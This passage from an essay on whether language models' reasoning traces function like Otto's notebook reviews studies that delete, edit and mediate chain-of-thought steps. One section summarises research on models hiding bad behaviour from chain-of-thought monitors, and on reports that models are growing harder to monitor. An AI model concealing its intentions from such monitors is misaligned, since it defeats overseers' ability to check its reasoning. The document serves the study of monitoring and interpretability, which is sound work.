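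Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system because an outside program consults the database and the model only receives the results. This objection is unrelated to redundancy, and the three do not all agree on how much it matters. It is weaker against a scratchpad, because the model generates the contents itself.

A model that scores 85% without a trace is in much the same position as Inga with her notebook. The small gap between its scores with and without the trace shows that it can reach most of the answers without the written steps, but doesn't show whether it used those steps when it had them.

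### Where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace. After each sentence of a trace, they inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it.

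Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of 500 competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens in the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The trace up to that point affects the answer, because the model gets these questions wrong without it. In many of the traces, the model also held a different answer with some confidence before settling on the final one. After the boundary, the models go on hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly changes.

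Finding the boundary this way requires a separate forced answer for every sentence. To avoid this, the researchers trained a small network to detect from the model's internal vectors when the model's final answer was fixed, and used it to stop the trace early. This shortened traces by a median of 6% to 55%, depending on the model and the task, with negligible loss of accuracy. The median was 35% for gpt-oss-20b on the 500 competition problems.

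The researchers located the boundary in hindsight, so if a late check had overturned the answer, they would normally have placed the boundary after it. A check that finds nothing wrong will therefore look unnecessary, even if checking is a good policy. Still, if stopping early barely reduces accuracy, late checks can't correct many answers on these tasks.

Another of the experiments suggests that text after the boundary still influences later passes. Using gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME, the researchers changed some of the numbers by up to five in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in the first condition the model still had all of its original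 working before the boundary. But when they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of cases, so altering text that the model did not need still changed its answer more than a quarter of the time.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked inside the network for the point at which the answer settles. They used the logit lens, which converts the vectors at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as though the network ended there, to track the probability of the correct answer from step to step. They then checked whether this signal had reached the answer at the same time as the written trace. Across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement varied widely. For example, it was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of symbolic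 logic problems and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. In 58.0% of the mismatches detected, the signal had already stabilised but the model went on writing what looked like deliberation.

This kind of timing has more to do with faithfulness than with reliance, but Li and colleagues also tested whether the answer depended on the late text. Replacing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut a trace at one of these late steps than when they cut it at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence, because a random cut will often fall before the model has reached an answer.

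They then compared timing with the accuracy gap in 35 combinations of model and task. Traces tended to help more where the timing agreed less, with a correlation of −0.42, although the planning problems strongly influenced this figure. A large accuracy gap can evidently occur with an early settling point, as we would expect if the first part of a trace provides most of the benefit and the rest adds little.

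### Deleting one step at a time

Both studies of the settling point used only open-weight models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the deletion test to 16 models, several of them closed. They told each model to think step by step, split its reply into sentences, and put the question to it again in a fresh prompt that included all the sentences but one. The share of deletions that changed the answer varied enormously:

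| Model | Film reviews (positive or negative) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4, reasoning version | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes a model use its steps. The second claim fits poorly with the results of Yu and colleagues, who found that on many tasks models came to depend less on their steps during this kind of training.

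These rates have several problems, starting with the text they describe. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of closed models such as o4-mini, so when Basu and Chakraborty deleted sentences from o4-mini's reply, they were testing an explanation that the model wrote for the user after its hidden trace. The fresh prompt also lets a reasoning model reason in private again. Grok 4's 1.4% shows that it can classify a film review without one sentence of its explanation, but is not evidence about how Grok uses a hidden trace.

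The high rate for o4-mini is doubtful for another reason. In a companion test, Basu and Chakraborty gave each model the original review and a single sentence of its reasoning. o4-mini recovered its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that most of o4-mini's outputs failed, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the token allowance. If outputs also failed in the deletion test, they could have been counted as changed answers, which would inflate the rate.

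The same suspicion applies to some of Basu and Chakraborty's accuracy gaps. Kimi K2.5 scored 79% on the reviews when it wrote out its reasoning and 3% when it had to answer directly. They tried several other wordings to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi scored 0% with each. But a model that couldn't judge reviews without reasoning should still get about half of them right by chance.

Answers can also change at a high rate because they are unstable to begin with. Nemotron Ultra changed its answer after 88.7% of deletions in the mathematics tasks, but it was right only 43% of the time.

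Even if every output were valid, low rates could understate how much the model relies on the written steps, because a trace can repeat a result. Suppose a trace states an intermediate result $k$ times, where $k$ is at least 2, and the model can take it from any of the copies. If researchers delete one copy, $k-1$ remain, so no single deletion changes the answer and every copy looks unnecessary. Yet the model might be unable to answer if they deleted all of them.

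Ordinary working contains this kind of repetition because each line usually restates the result of the line before. Take a trace that reads "16 × 3 = 48. 48 + 5 = 53. 53 × 2 = 106." Removing the first sentence leaves the 48 in the second, and removing the second leaves the 53 in the third. Removing the third leaves the model with one easy multiplication to do. Step necessity could therefore be zero even though the model used every line to write the next. Basu and Chakraborty use the term "scaffolding" for traces that raise accuracy although no single step matters, and they infer that the steps are interchangeable. These three lines would fit their description, but they are not interchangeable.

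They consider redundancy but reject it because they read an upper bound as a lower bound. If a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, they reason, deleting one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity $N \leq 1/k$. They take GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% to imply at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for judging a film review. But the inequality rearranges to $k \leq 1/N$, so the model could have at most 1,000 routes, and having only two would be consistent with the bound.

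One of their own experiments suggests that the answer depends less on the written steps when the model can easily get it from the input. They wrote artificial reviews and tested three models whose answers had rarely changed after deletions in other tests. When a review contained a single clear cue, deletions changed the answer 3–18% of the time. When it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the rate rose to 28–35%. The model always had access to the review, so with one clear cue it could get the verdict from there even without the deleted sentences.

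### The smallest set of steps that will do

Researchers can avoid the problem of repeated steps by making deletions cumulative. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five open-weight models and mathematics problems that a model solved with a trace and usually failed without one. They first removed any step that gave away the answer by itself, and kept the shortest opening stretch of the trace that was enough for a correct answer. They then removed steps one at a time, leaving a step out permanently only if the model still got the answer right in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably probable as something the model would write. This procedure can remove $k-1$ copies of a result that appears $k$ times, but it keeps the last copy if the model needs it.

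The remaining steps made up 18–31% of the opening stretch and a smaller share of the whole trace. So even on problems where these models need a trace, they can do without most of its steps. Reading the trace is a poor way to identify which steps matter. Given the full trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished important steps from removable ones with at most 60% accuracy, while a small network using the internal vectors of the model that wrote the trace reached 80% or more.

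The smallest set is not unique. If the same result appears in the fourth step and the ninth, either could remain, depending on the order of removal. Removing steps in a random order left 22–33% of them, only slightly more than the researchers' best method, which ranked steps by their influence inside the network. Inga's case applies to parts of a trace as much as to the whole, since a model that can reach its answer with a quarter of its steps may well have used more of them when it had them all.

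### Tasks that a model cannot do without a trace

The redundancy problem goes away when a model cannot reach the answer without the written steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) based a safety argument on such cases. They distinguish a trace that rationalises an answer from one that is part of computing it. They expect some severe harms to require the second kind of trace, because a model could not carry them out without complex, multi-step reasoning.

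To test this, they revisited earlier experiments in which models had behaved badly without revealing it in their traces, and made the bad behaviour more difficult. The models then had to reason through it in writing, where a monitor could see it. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

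If a model fails without a trace and succeeds with one, that is good evidence that its answer relies on the trace, provided that a string of dots in place of the trace would not have worked just as well. It is weaker evidence that the trace mentions everything that mattered, because a detail in the prompt can affect the answer through the model's internal states as it writes the trace, even if the words never refer to that detail.

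Whether a task requires a trace also depends on the model, and recent models need one less often. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper reports that models reason better without a trace when their base model, the network after its initial training on text, has lower perplexity. Developers already try to lower perplexity in that training, so this ability grows with ordinary progress.

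The OpenAI researchers found that some changes to a network's architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of looped transformers, a design that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. These networks send their vectors through the same layers more than once in a forward pass, so they can do more sequential work before each token. If scratchpads help because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, as Nye and colleagues suspected, looped transformers should have less need for written steps.

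OpenAI's researchers treat improvement in reasoning without written steps as one sign that models will become harder to monitor. Drawing on pre-release testing, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The findings on perplexity and architecture are about what models can do without a trace. They don't show that models have stopped using traces on problems they could now solve without one. But they do leave fewer tasks where researchers can tell that a model relies on its trace by seeing it fail without one. On tasks the model can solve either way, researchers have to change what the trace contains and see whether the answer changes to match.

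## Automatic endorsement of what has been written

Changing a step in a model's trace and checking whether the answer changes shows whether the model uses the trace, and also bears on the third condition, which concerns trust. Clark and Chalmers write of Otto that "upon retrieving information from the notebook he automatically endorses it". In Clark's later version, which allows exceptions, the information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", whereas people often weigh what others tell them.

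The condition separates memory from sources that a person weighs before trusting. Inga doesn't suspect her memory of misleading her about the museum's address, but she might suspect a stranger who gave her directions. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks sit in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so their users have reason to be on guard. Clark turns this objection into a test. The less someone guards against deception when using a channel, the more the channel resembles an internal one. If Otto noticed that someone was altering his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Thoughts inside the head can lose this status too, as when a person suspects that aliens inserted them and becomes wary of them.

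Researchers can't directly observe whether a language model trusts what it has written, so they have to measure its behavior. One way to adapt Clark and Chalmers's criterion, though it goes beyond what they wrote, is to measure how often a model uses a written step without rechecking it. If researchers change the written carry in 29 + 57 from 1 to 0, a model that uses the altered digit writes 76. A model that writes 86 may have corrected the mistake or never used the digit, and a model that writes 96 has become confused. Scoring answers only as right or wrong therefore doesn't distinguish correcting the digit from ignoring it, or accepting it from being confused.

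### Edited checklists and program traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, reduced this ambiguity by choosing tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate text. In one task, the model marks a chemistry student's work against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In the others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or traces a short Python program line by line.

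After the model had written its checklist or trace, the researchers edited that text and had the model add only the final answer. They changed correct text so that it implied a different answer, and replaced incorrect text with the correct version. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the edited text for six of the 12 models, and the average for all 12.

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Table queries | Python traces |
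|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 50% | 31% | 35% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 72% | 83% | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 41% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 60% | 71% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 74% | 64% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 12% | 77% | 17% |
| Average of all 12 | 58% | 55% | 48% | 30% |

On the Python task, a model can score low for following edited traces while still giving correct answers. For example, one function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace gives an intermediate value of 4, and the answer is 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7, which implies an answer of 14. A model that still answers 8 has failed to follow the edited trace, but it is right about the function, which is still in its context. Qwen3 235B's answers agreed with its own traces 74% of the time before the edits, but with the edited traces only 17% of the time.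 Somov and colleagues suggest that models that are good at code work out the answer directly from the function.

The models were less able to do the chemistry grading on their own, giving the right grade only 27% of the time on average without a checklist. Most of the larger models followed the edited checklist in about four out of five cases. Whether a model accepts a step evidently depends on whether it has another way to reach the answer.

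Most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that removed one, but the two kinds of edit involved different questions. The researchers could correct a checklist only where the model had gone wrong, so the corrections probably fell on harder items. The difference therefore does not establish that models accept errors more readily than corrections.

Telling the models to trust the edited text had mixed effects. The strongest instruction, which called the text "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", raised Qwen3 32B's rate on fact-checking from 60% to 84% but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 41% to 28%. Qwen3 235B's rate fell from 12% to 1%, and its accuracy dropped to zero. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to make a model wrong every time when there are only two possible verdicts, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of its outputs. Unreadable outputs may also explain its 12%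 in the table.

Somov and colleagues also let models hand the final calculation to an outside program. The models then only had to pass on the edited text, and in most cases the drop in consistency after an edit almost disappeared. The researchers infer that many of the earlier failures happened because the models had trouble calculating the answer, which is plausible for long checklists. But the researchers had instructed the models to pass the text on rather than work out the answer themselves, and a model can copy a line without accepting it.

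The researchers had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so these structures were part of an ordinary reply. The models also had to answer immediately after the edit, so they could not object to it first.

### Room to object

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (*Fragile Thoughts*, 2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution to a school mathematics problem and had them finish it. They altered the start in five ways: a wrong result, a change of units, a false claim about the calculation that was attributed to the problem's author, missing steps, and irrelevant additions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered start.

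| Model | Wrong result | Changed units | False claim | Missing steps | Irrelevant additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
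| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Wrong results did by far the most damage, almost all of it to small or older models. When the solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o mini halved that and answered 27 without comment. When a different solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the 89 was a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also recovered from the 89. It wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, but never identified the wrong number.

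Some of the accuracy was lost for reasons other than acceptance. In one problem, someone does five more squats each day, and the altered solution added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B took the daily increase itself to grow by five and answered 60 instead of 45, but it didn't adopt the false sum. The figures for changed units are also doubtful, because many questions didn't specify a unit and a model could be marked wrong for giving a correct time in seconds.

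The models in that experiment were continuing a solution that someone else had written. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead used models' own traces. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, only on problems that all nine could solve. They stopped each trace at a chosen point, altered it there, and had the same model continue it eight times.

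Most of the models nearly always recovered from wrong steps in a logic problem. After one wrong step, QwQ-32B still reached the right answer 99.8% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 95.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 63.4%. After five wrong steps, each separated by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the figures were 99.1%, 88.1% and 45.6%.

Because the models could write freely, the researchers could look for signs of checking, using another language model to pick out sentences that express doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up 15.3% of sentences in unaltered traces. The share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step also made the trace 9–32% longer. This suggests that the models often corrected the mistakes. They sometimes checked correct steps too.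 When the researchers inserted a valid step written by another model, one model responded, "Wait, actually, that's correct", and explained why.

How much a model checks what it has already written also depends on the style of that text. When the researchers paraphrased a trace, most of the hedging disappeared, and the model continued in the same confident tone. Only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

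Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much worse results from some models from the same family. They started the trace with a complete solution that a weaker model had written and that ended in a wrong answer, and accuracy dropped heavily. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot, but accuracy stayed below what the models achieved when they solved the problem from scratch. The results most likely differ because a model in von Recum's experiment had a sound trace with one bad step in it, while these models had no sound reasoning to return to.

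Planted errors may also be easier to overcome than a model's own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined traces with naturally occurring failures. Reasoning models still reached the right answer in 23.0% of these cases on visual puzzles, and models of both kinds did so in roughly 46% on mathematics problems with pictures. These rates are far below QwQ-32B's, but the comparison is uneven because Von Recum and colleagues had excluded every problem that any of their models got wrong, whereas natural errors tend to occur where a model is weak.

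A model can reach a good final result without correcting its error. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether AI agents can undo mistaken actions, which is harder than revising a line of text. In one of its environments, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place.

### Dotto and the model that catches its mistake

Suppose one model carries every altered digit forward, while another finds the mistake, points it out and fixes it. The first model satisfies the condition perfectly and the second fails it, even though the second seems to make fuller use of its trace. The first needs only the digit, while the second has to process the step, compare it with the question, and write a replacement for later passes to use.

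The condition causes similar trouble when applied to people. In a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Kenneth Aizawa describes a man called Dotto who never trusts or relies on the names that come to mind when he sees a face, even though they are always right. If memories require endorsement, Dotto does not remember anyone's name, which seems absurd. In the discussion below the post, Aizawa supposes that Dotto trusted his memory until an article wrongly persuaded him not to. Nothing in his head has changed except his opinion of his memory, so it is hard to believe that he lost the memories by reading. Aizawa also describes Doubting Dan, who repeats lists of nonsense syllables as accurately as anyone else but is convinced that he is getting them all wrong. Aizawa concludes that trust is irrelevant to whether something is part of a person's memory.

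Chalmers replied that he and Clark had never meant their conditions to be necessary, only to identify the features that make Otto a clear case of belief. Aizawa could fairly answer that they had used the same features to doubt whether information on the internet counts as a person's beliefs. Daniel Weiskopf suggested that endorsement turns a memory into a belief. On this view, Dotto remembers that a woman's name is Betty but doesn't believe it. Aizawa welcomed the distinction, since it would mean that the conditions are not conditions on memory as such.

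Weiskopf's distinction applies well to a trace. A person doing long multiplication may write a wrong carry, notice it and cross it out. She no longer accepts the digit, but writing it and crossing it out were both part of how she did the calculation. Endorsement may matter to whether a model believes what its trace says, but it matters much less to whether the trace was part of the reasoning.

An experiment would also distinguish Dotto from Dan. Dotto doesn't act on the names, so he fails the condition of reliance as well. The model most like him would recompute every step from the question and ignore what it had written, so its trace would have no effect on its answer. Dan doubts his answers but gives them anyway, like a model that writes "I'm not sure about this" and then uses the number. A test that measures whether a step is used later would count Dan as endorsing his memories despite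 his doubts. This is probably the right result for a model, since we know much more about what it does with a step than about any attitude it might have.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that ordinary human memory fails the condition too. People monitor what they recall, judge how reliable it seems, and reject some of it before it becomes a belief. If so, a strict demand for automatic endorsement would exclude human memory, which Clark and Chalmers used as their standard.

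Most of these problems would be avoided by a weaker condition, that the system accepts a written step by default and remains open to correcting it. One commenter on Aizawa's post cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's finding that people accept a thought automatically and need effort to reject it. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, also describes the condition as endorsement by default. He says that checking a source keeps it reliable but makes it less like a memory, and argues that this tension disappears if the checks take no extra attention. For example, Otto would recognise a stranger's handwriting in his notebook without trying to. Safeguards could also work in the background in a network where all the stored information affects every response.

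Parsell was writing about human minds, but a forward pass does combine the question with the trace in a single computation. A wrong carry could therefore lead the model to produce "Wait" as its next token without a separate check. If the model then writes a paragraph redoing the sum, that is open scrutiny, which the weaker condition allows as long as it is the exception.

Testing this condition takes two rates, one for sound steps and one for false steps. Each is the share of steps that the model carries forward without rechecking:

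| Behaviour | Sound steps | False steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copies anything | High | High |
| Accepts by default, corrects errors | High | Low |
| Recomputes everything, like Dotto | Low | Low |

Most experiments have measured only something close to the second rate. The best available hint about the first is that about 85% of sentences in von Recum's unaltered traces expressed no doubt, while doubt rose when something was wrong. This pattern fits acceptance by default, but a model that silently recomputed a step could also sound confident while ignoring what it wrote. Researchers could rule this out by altering a step that the model cannot recompute, such as a number it picked at random earlier in the trace. A model that accepts its trace by default should use the new number.

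### Steps that the model did not write

Prior endorsement requires the material to be there because the system accepted it earlier. A step that the model wrote in its own trace has roughly this history, unlike one that a researcher inserted, because the model usually gave its tokens a fairly high probability before they entered the trace. The parallel is loose, since sampling sometimes selects a token that the model rated as unlikely. Some beliefs also lack such a history. In the discussion with Aizawa, Chalmers agreed that people believe kangaroos can't fly even if they have never considered the question.

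*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers some evidence that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. The benchmark's measure of this gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models, none of them reasoning models, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) points out. This is close to the distinction Clark wanted between a memory and another person's opinion. However, the main test used planted errors, so the models had not written the text in either case. The test varied whether the text appeared as their own output or as someone else's.

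Reasoning models seem to be poor at detecting whether a trace has been altered. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the traces they showed to four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Even when warned that someone might have changed the trace, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, and often no better. Without the warning, they performed at chance. They did no better with their own traces than with other models'. When told that a trace contained an irrelevant inserted step, they could often locate it (42.5% to 89.5% of the time), but they almost never located a paraphrased or missing step.

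A model might still treat its own steps differently without being able to report it, so its behaviour needs checking too. Von Recum and colleagues had three models continue their own and one another's altered traces. For 99.3% of problems, QwQ-32B usually reached the right answer when continuing its own traces, compared with 97.1% and 98.4% when continuing those of the other two models. For the smallest model, the figures were 65.3% with its own traces and about 67% with the others'. The result depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which had written it.

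## Causal coupling between the text and the answer

Clark and Chalmers describe causal coupling as running in both directions. A model and its trace automatically meet half of this condition, since the model's forward passes set the probabilities for every token in the trace. The other half requires the trace to influence the answer, and whether it does is an open question.

The case of Twin Otto shows how to test for causal coupling. He is a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. Otto walks to 53rd Street, while Twin Otto walks to 51st. The case works like a controlled experiment. Both men carry, consult and trust a notebook, and only one entry differs, so that entry must explain why they end up on different streets. Twin Otto also goes to the very street in his notebook rather than getting lost or giving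 up, which would be a strange coincidence if he weren't using it.

Clark and Chalmers contrast this with older thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, in which two identical people have different beliefs because their surroundings differ. For example, one lives among lakes of water and the other among lakes of a different liquid that looks the same. Those surroundings matter only through each person's history, and the two people behave identically. Otto's notebook, however, affects what he does now. A trace differs from a model's training text in a similar way. Both influence the answer, but the training text does so only through its past effect on the network, while the trace is in the context as the model answers.

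### Three causal graphs

A trace can agree with the answer for different reasons. The table shows three as causal graphs, where an arrow means that one thing influences another. The hidden state is whatever the network has computed internally from the question.

| Graph | Arrows | Effect of changing a step in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | question → trace → answer | The answer changes to match |
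| Common cause | question → hidden state; hidden state → trace; hidden state → answer | The answer stays the same |
| Mixture | The arrows of both | The answer changes sometimes, or becomes less certain |

Low air pressure is a common cause of a barometer's reading and a storm. The needle therefore predicts the storm, but turning it by hand won't change the weather. We can't tell which graph is right by reading a model's traces, because the trace will normally match the answer in all three.

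Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested which causal graph fits GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on six tasks in arithmetic, school mathematics and logic. They tested the arrow from trace to answer by keeping the prompt fixed and putting random digits into the written calculations, or negating some statements in a logical argument. They tested for a path around the trace by keeping the trace fixed and rewording the instructions, or adding a remark such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They drew an arrow wherever a change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

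GPT-3.5 gave very different results on two of the tasks. On school mathematics, random digits in the trace cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, a fully correct trace raised it to 100%, and the wrong suggestion had no effect. These results fit well with a causal chain from question to trace to answer. When the model added long numbers, random digits in the trace made almost no difference (78.2% against 76.4%), and even a fully correct trace didn't help, but the wrong suggestion cut accuracy to 22.8% with the trace unchanged. GPT-3.5 wrote out the addition but took its answer from somewhere else. When its written addition was wrong, its answer was still right over 60% of the time.

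Of the 24 pairs of model and task, four fitted the chain, five the common cause and ten the mixture. In the other five, neither kind of change had a significant effect, which Bao and colleagues call isolation. But they changed only the wording around the question, not the question itself. In these five cases the model may well have worked out the answer directly from the question, which would make them more like the common cause than the name suggests.

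Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five reasoning models in *Correlation or Causation*. The chain fitted 63% of the pairs, compared with 30% for ordinary models. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had this training, fitted the chain on five of six tasks, while models that had only learned to imitate R1's traces fitted it on three. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that such training often made answers less dependent on the trace, but the tasks differ, so both results could be right.

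DeepSeek-R1 writes a long trace in its scratchpad and then a shorter worked solution for the user. When Fu and colleagues put random content in the scratchpad and kept the worked solution, accuracy on multiplication fell only from 99.0% to 98.8%. The original trace could still have affected the answer through the worked solution, which R1 wrote after the trace and which would preserve any results taken from it. The experiment shows only that the scratchpad had little effect on the answer apart from its effect on the worked solution.

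These labels are fairly crude. R1's and GPT-4's multiplication both count as chains, but random digits in the worked solution reduced R1's accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2% and GPT-4's from 81.6% to 4.0%. The labels also depend on small differences. R1's addition counts as a mixture because a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-4's work on school mathematics counts as a chain in the 2024 study and as isolation in the 2025 one.

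### How much of the effect goes through the trace

A better measure would capture how much of the question's influence on the answer passes through the trace. Pearl (2013) defines direct and indirect effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. Pearl imagines a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, we would give a patient the drug but hold his aspirin at the amount he would take without the drug. To find the indirect effect, we would withhold the drug but give him the amount of aspirin he would have taken with it. For a language model, the question corresponds to the drug and the trace to the aspirin.

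Let $q$ be a question and $q'$ an altered version of it. Let $T(q)$ be the trace that the model writes for $q$, and let $Y(q, t)$ be the probability that the model gives the answer that fits the altered question when its context contains question $q$ and trace $t$. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then

$$\text{TE} = E[Y(q', T(q'))] - E[Y(q, T(q))]$$

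$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(q', T(q))] - E[Y(q, T(q))]$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(q, T(q'))] - E[Y(q, T(q))]$$

where $E$ is an average over many traces, since a model that samples its tokens won't write the same trace every time.

Suppose the question is 29 + 57 and the altered question is 24 + 57, whose answer is 81. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 81.

| | Trace written for 29 + 57 | Trace written for 24 + 57 |
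|---|---|---|
| Question is 29 + 57 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Question is 24 + 57 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

The total effect is 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90. Changing the question alone gives a direct effect of 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, and changing the trace alone gives an indirect effect of 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, so about 87% of the total effect (0.78 out of 0.90) passes through the trace. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.88 instead of 0.90 because changing the trace makes slightly more difference when the question agrees with it. Measured under the altered question, the effect of the trace is 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80, or 89% of the total.

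Suppose that changing the question alone gives 0.85 and changing the trace alone gives 0.05, with the other two figures as before. The total effect is still 0.90, but the direct effect is 0.83 and the indirect effect is only 0.03. This model would be indistinguishable from the one in the table in ordinary use. In the experiment by Bao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 looked much like this model when it did addition.

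Sometimes the total effect can't be divided into direct and indirect effects. For example, a model might compare its trace with the question and decline to answer when they disagree. Changing either one alone might leave the probability of the answer at 0.02, so the direct and indirect effects would both be zero even though the total effect is 0.90. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without it. Two low figures therefore don't establish that the trace doesn't affect the answer, and researchers should report all four probabilities.

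In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because doctors would have to test the same patients with and without the drug. Researchers can largely avoid this problem with language models by running the same network on both questions and swapping the traces. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes the direct effect in a way that suits this swap, as the effect of changing the cause while the intermediate is still drawn at random from its baseline distribution.

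Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this analysis to written reasoning, taking a high indirect effect to mean that a model's answer depends more on its steps than on the problem. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used it to study how much hints affect the answer directly and how much they do so through the reasoning trace. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Llama 3.3 70B showed a clear indirect effect on both sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked an option. For Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the traces it wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely. How much of a hint's effect passes through the trace evidently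 depends on the input as well as the model.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, followed the indirect effect sentence by sentence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, and chose 40 traces in which the model gave that option without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer openings of each trace after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. This is close to the two-way influence that Clark and Chalmers describe, because each sentence affects the next one the model writes. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from the hint, because the researchers had picked traces that ended in the hinted answer. Such a trace would push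 the model towards that answer even if the trace had arisen by chance.

### When an edit is unlike anything the model writes

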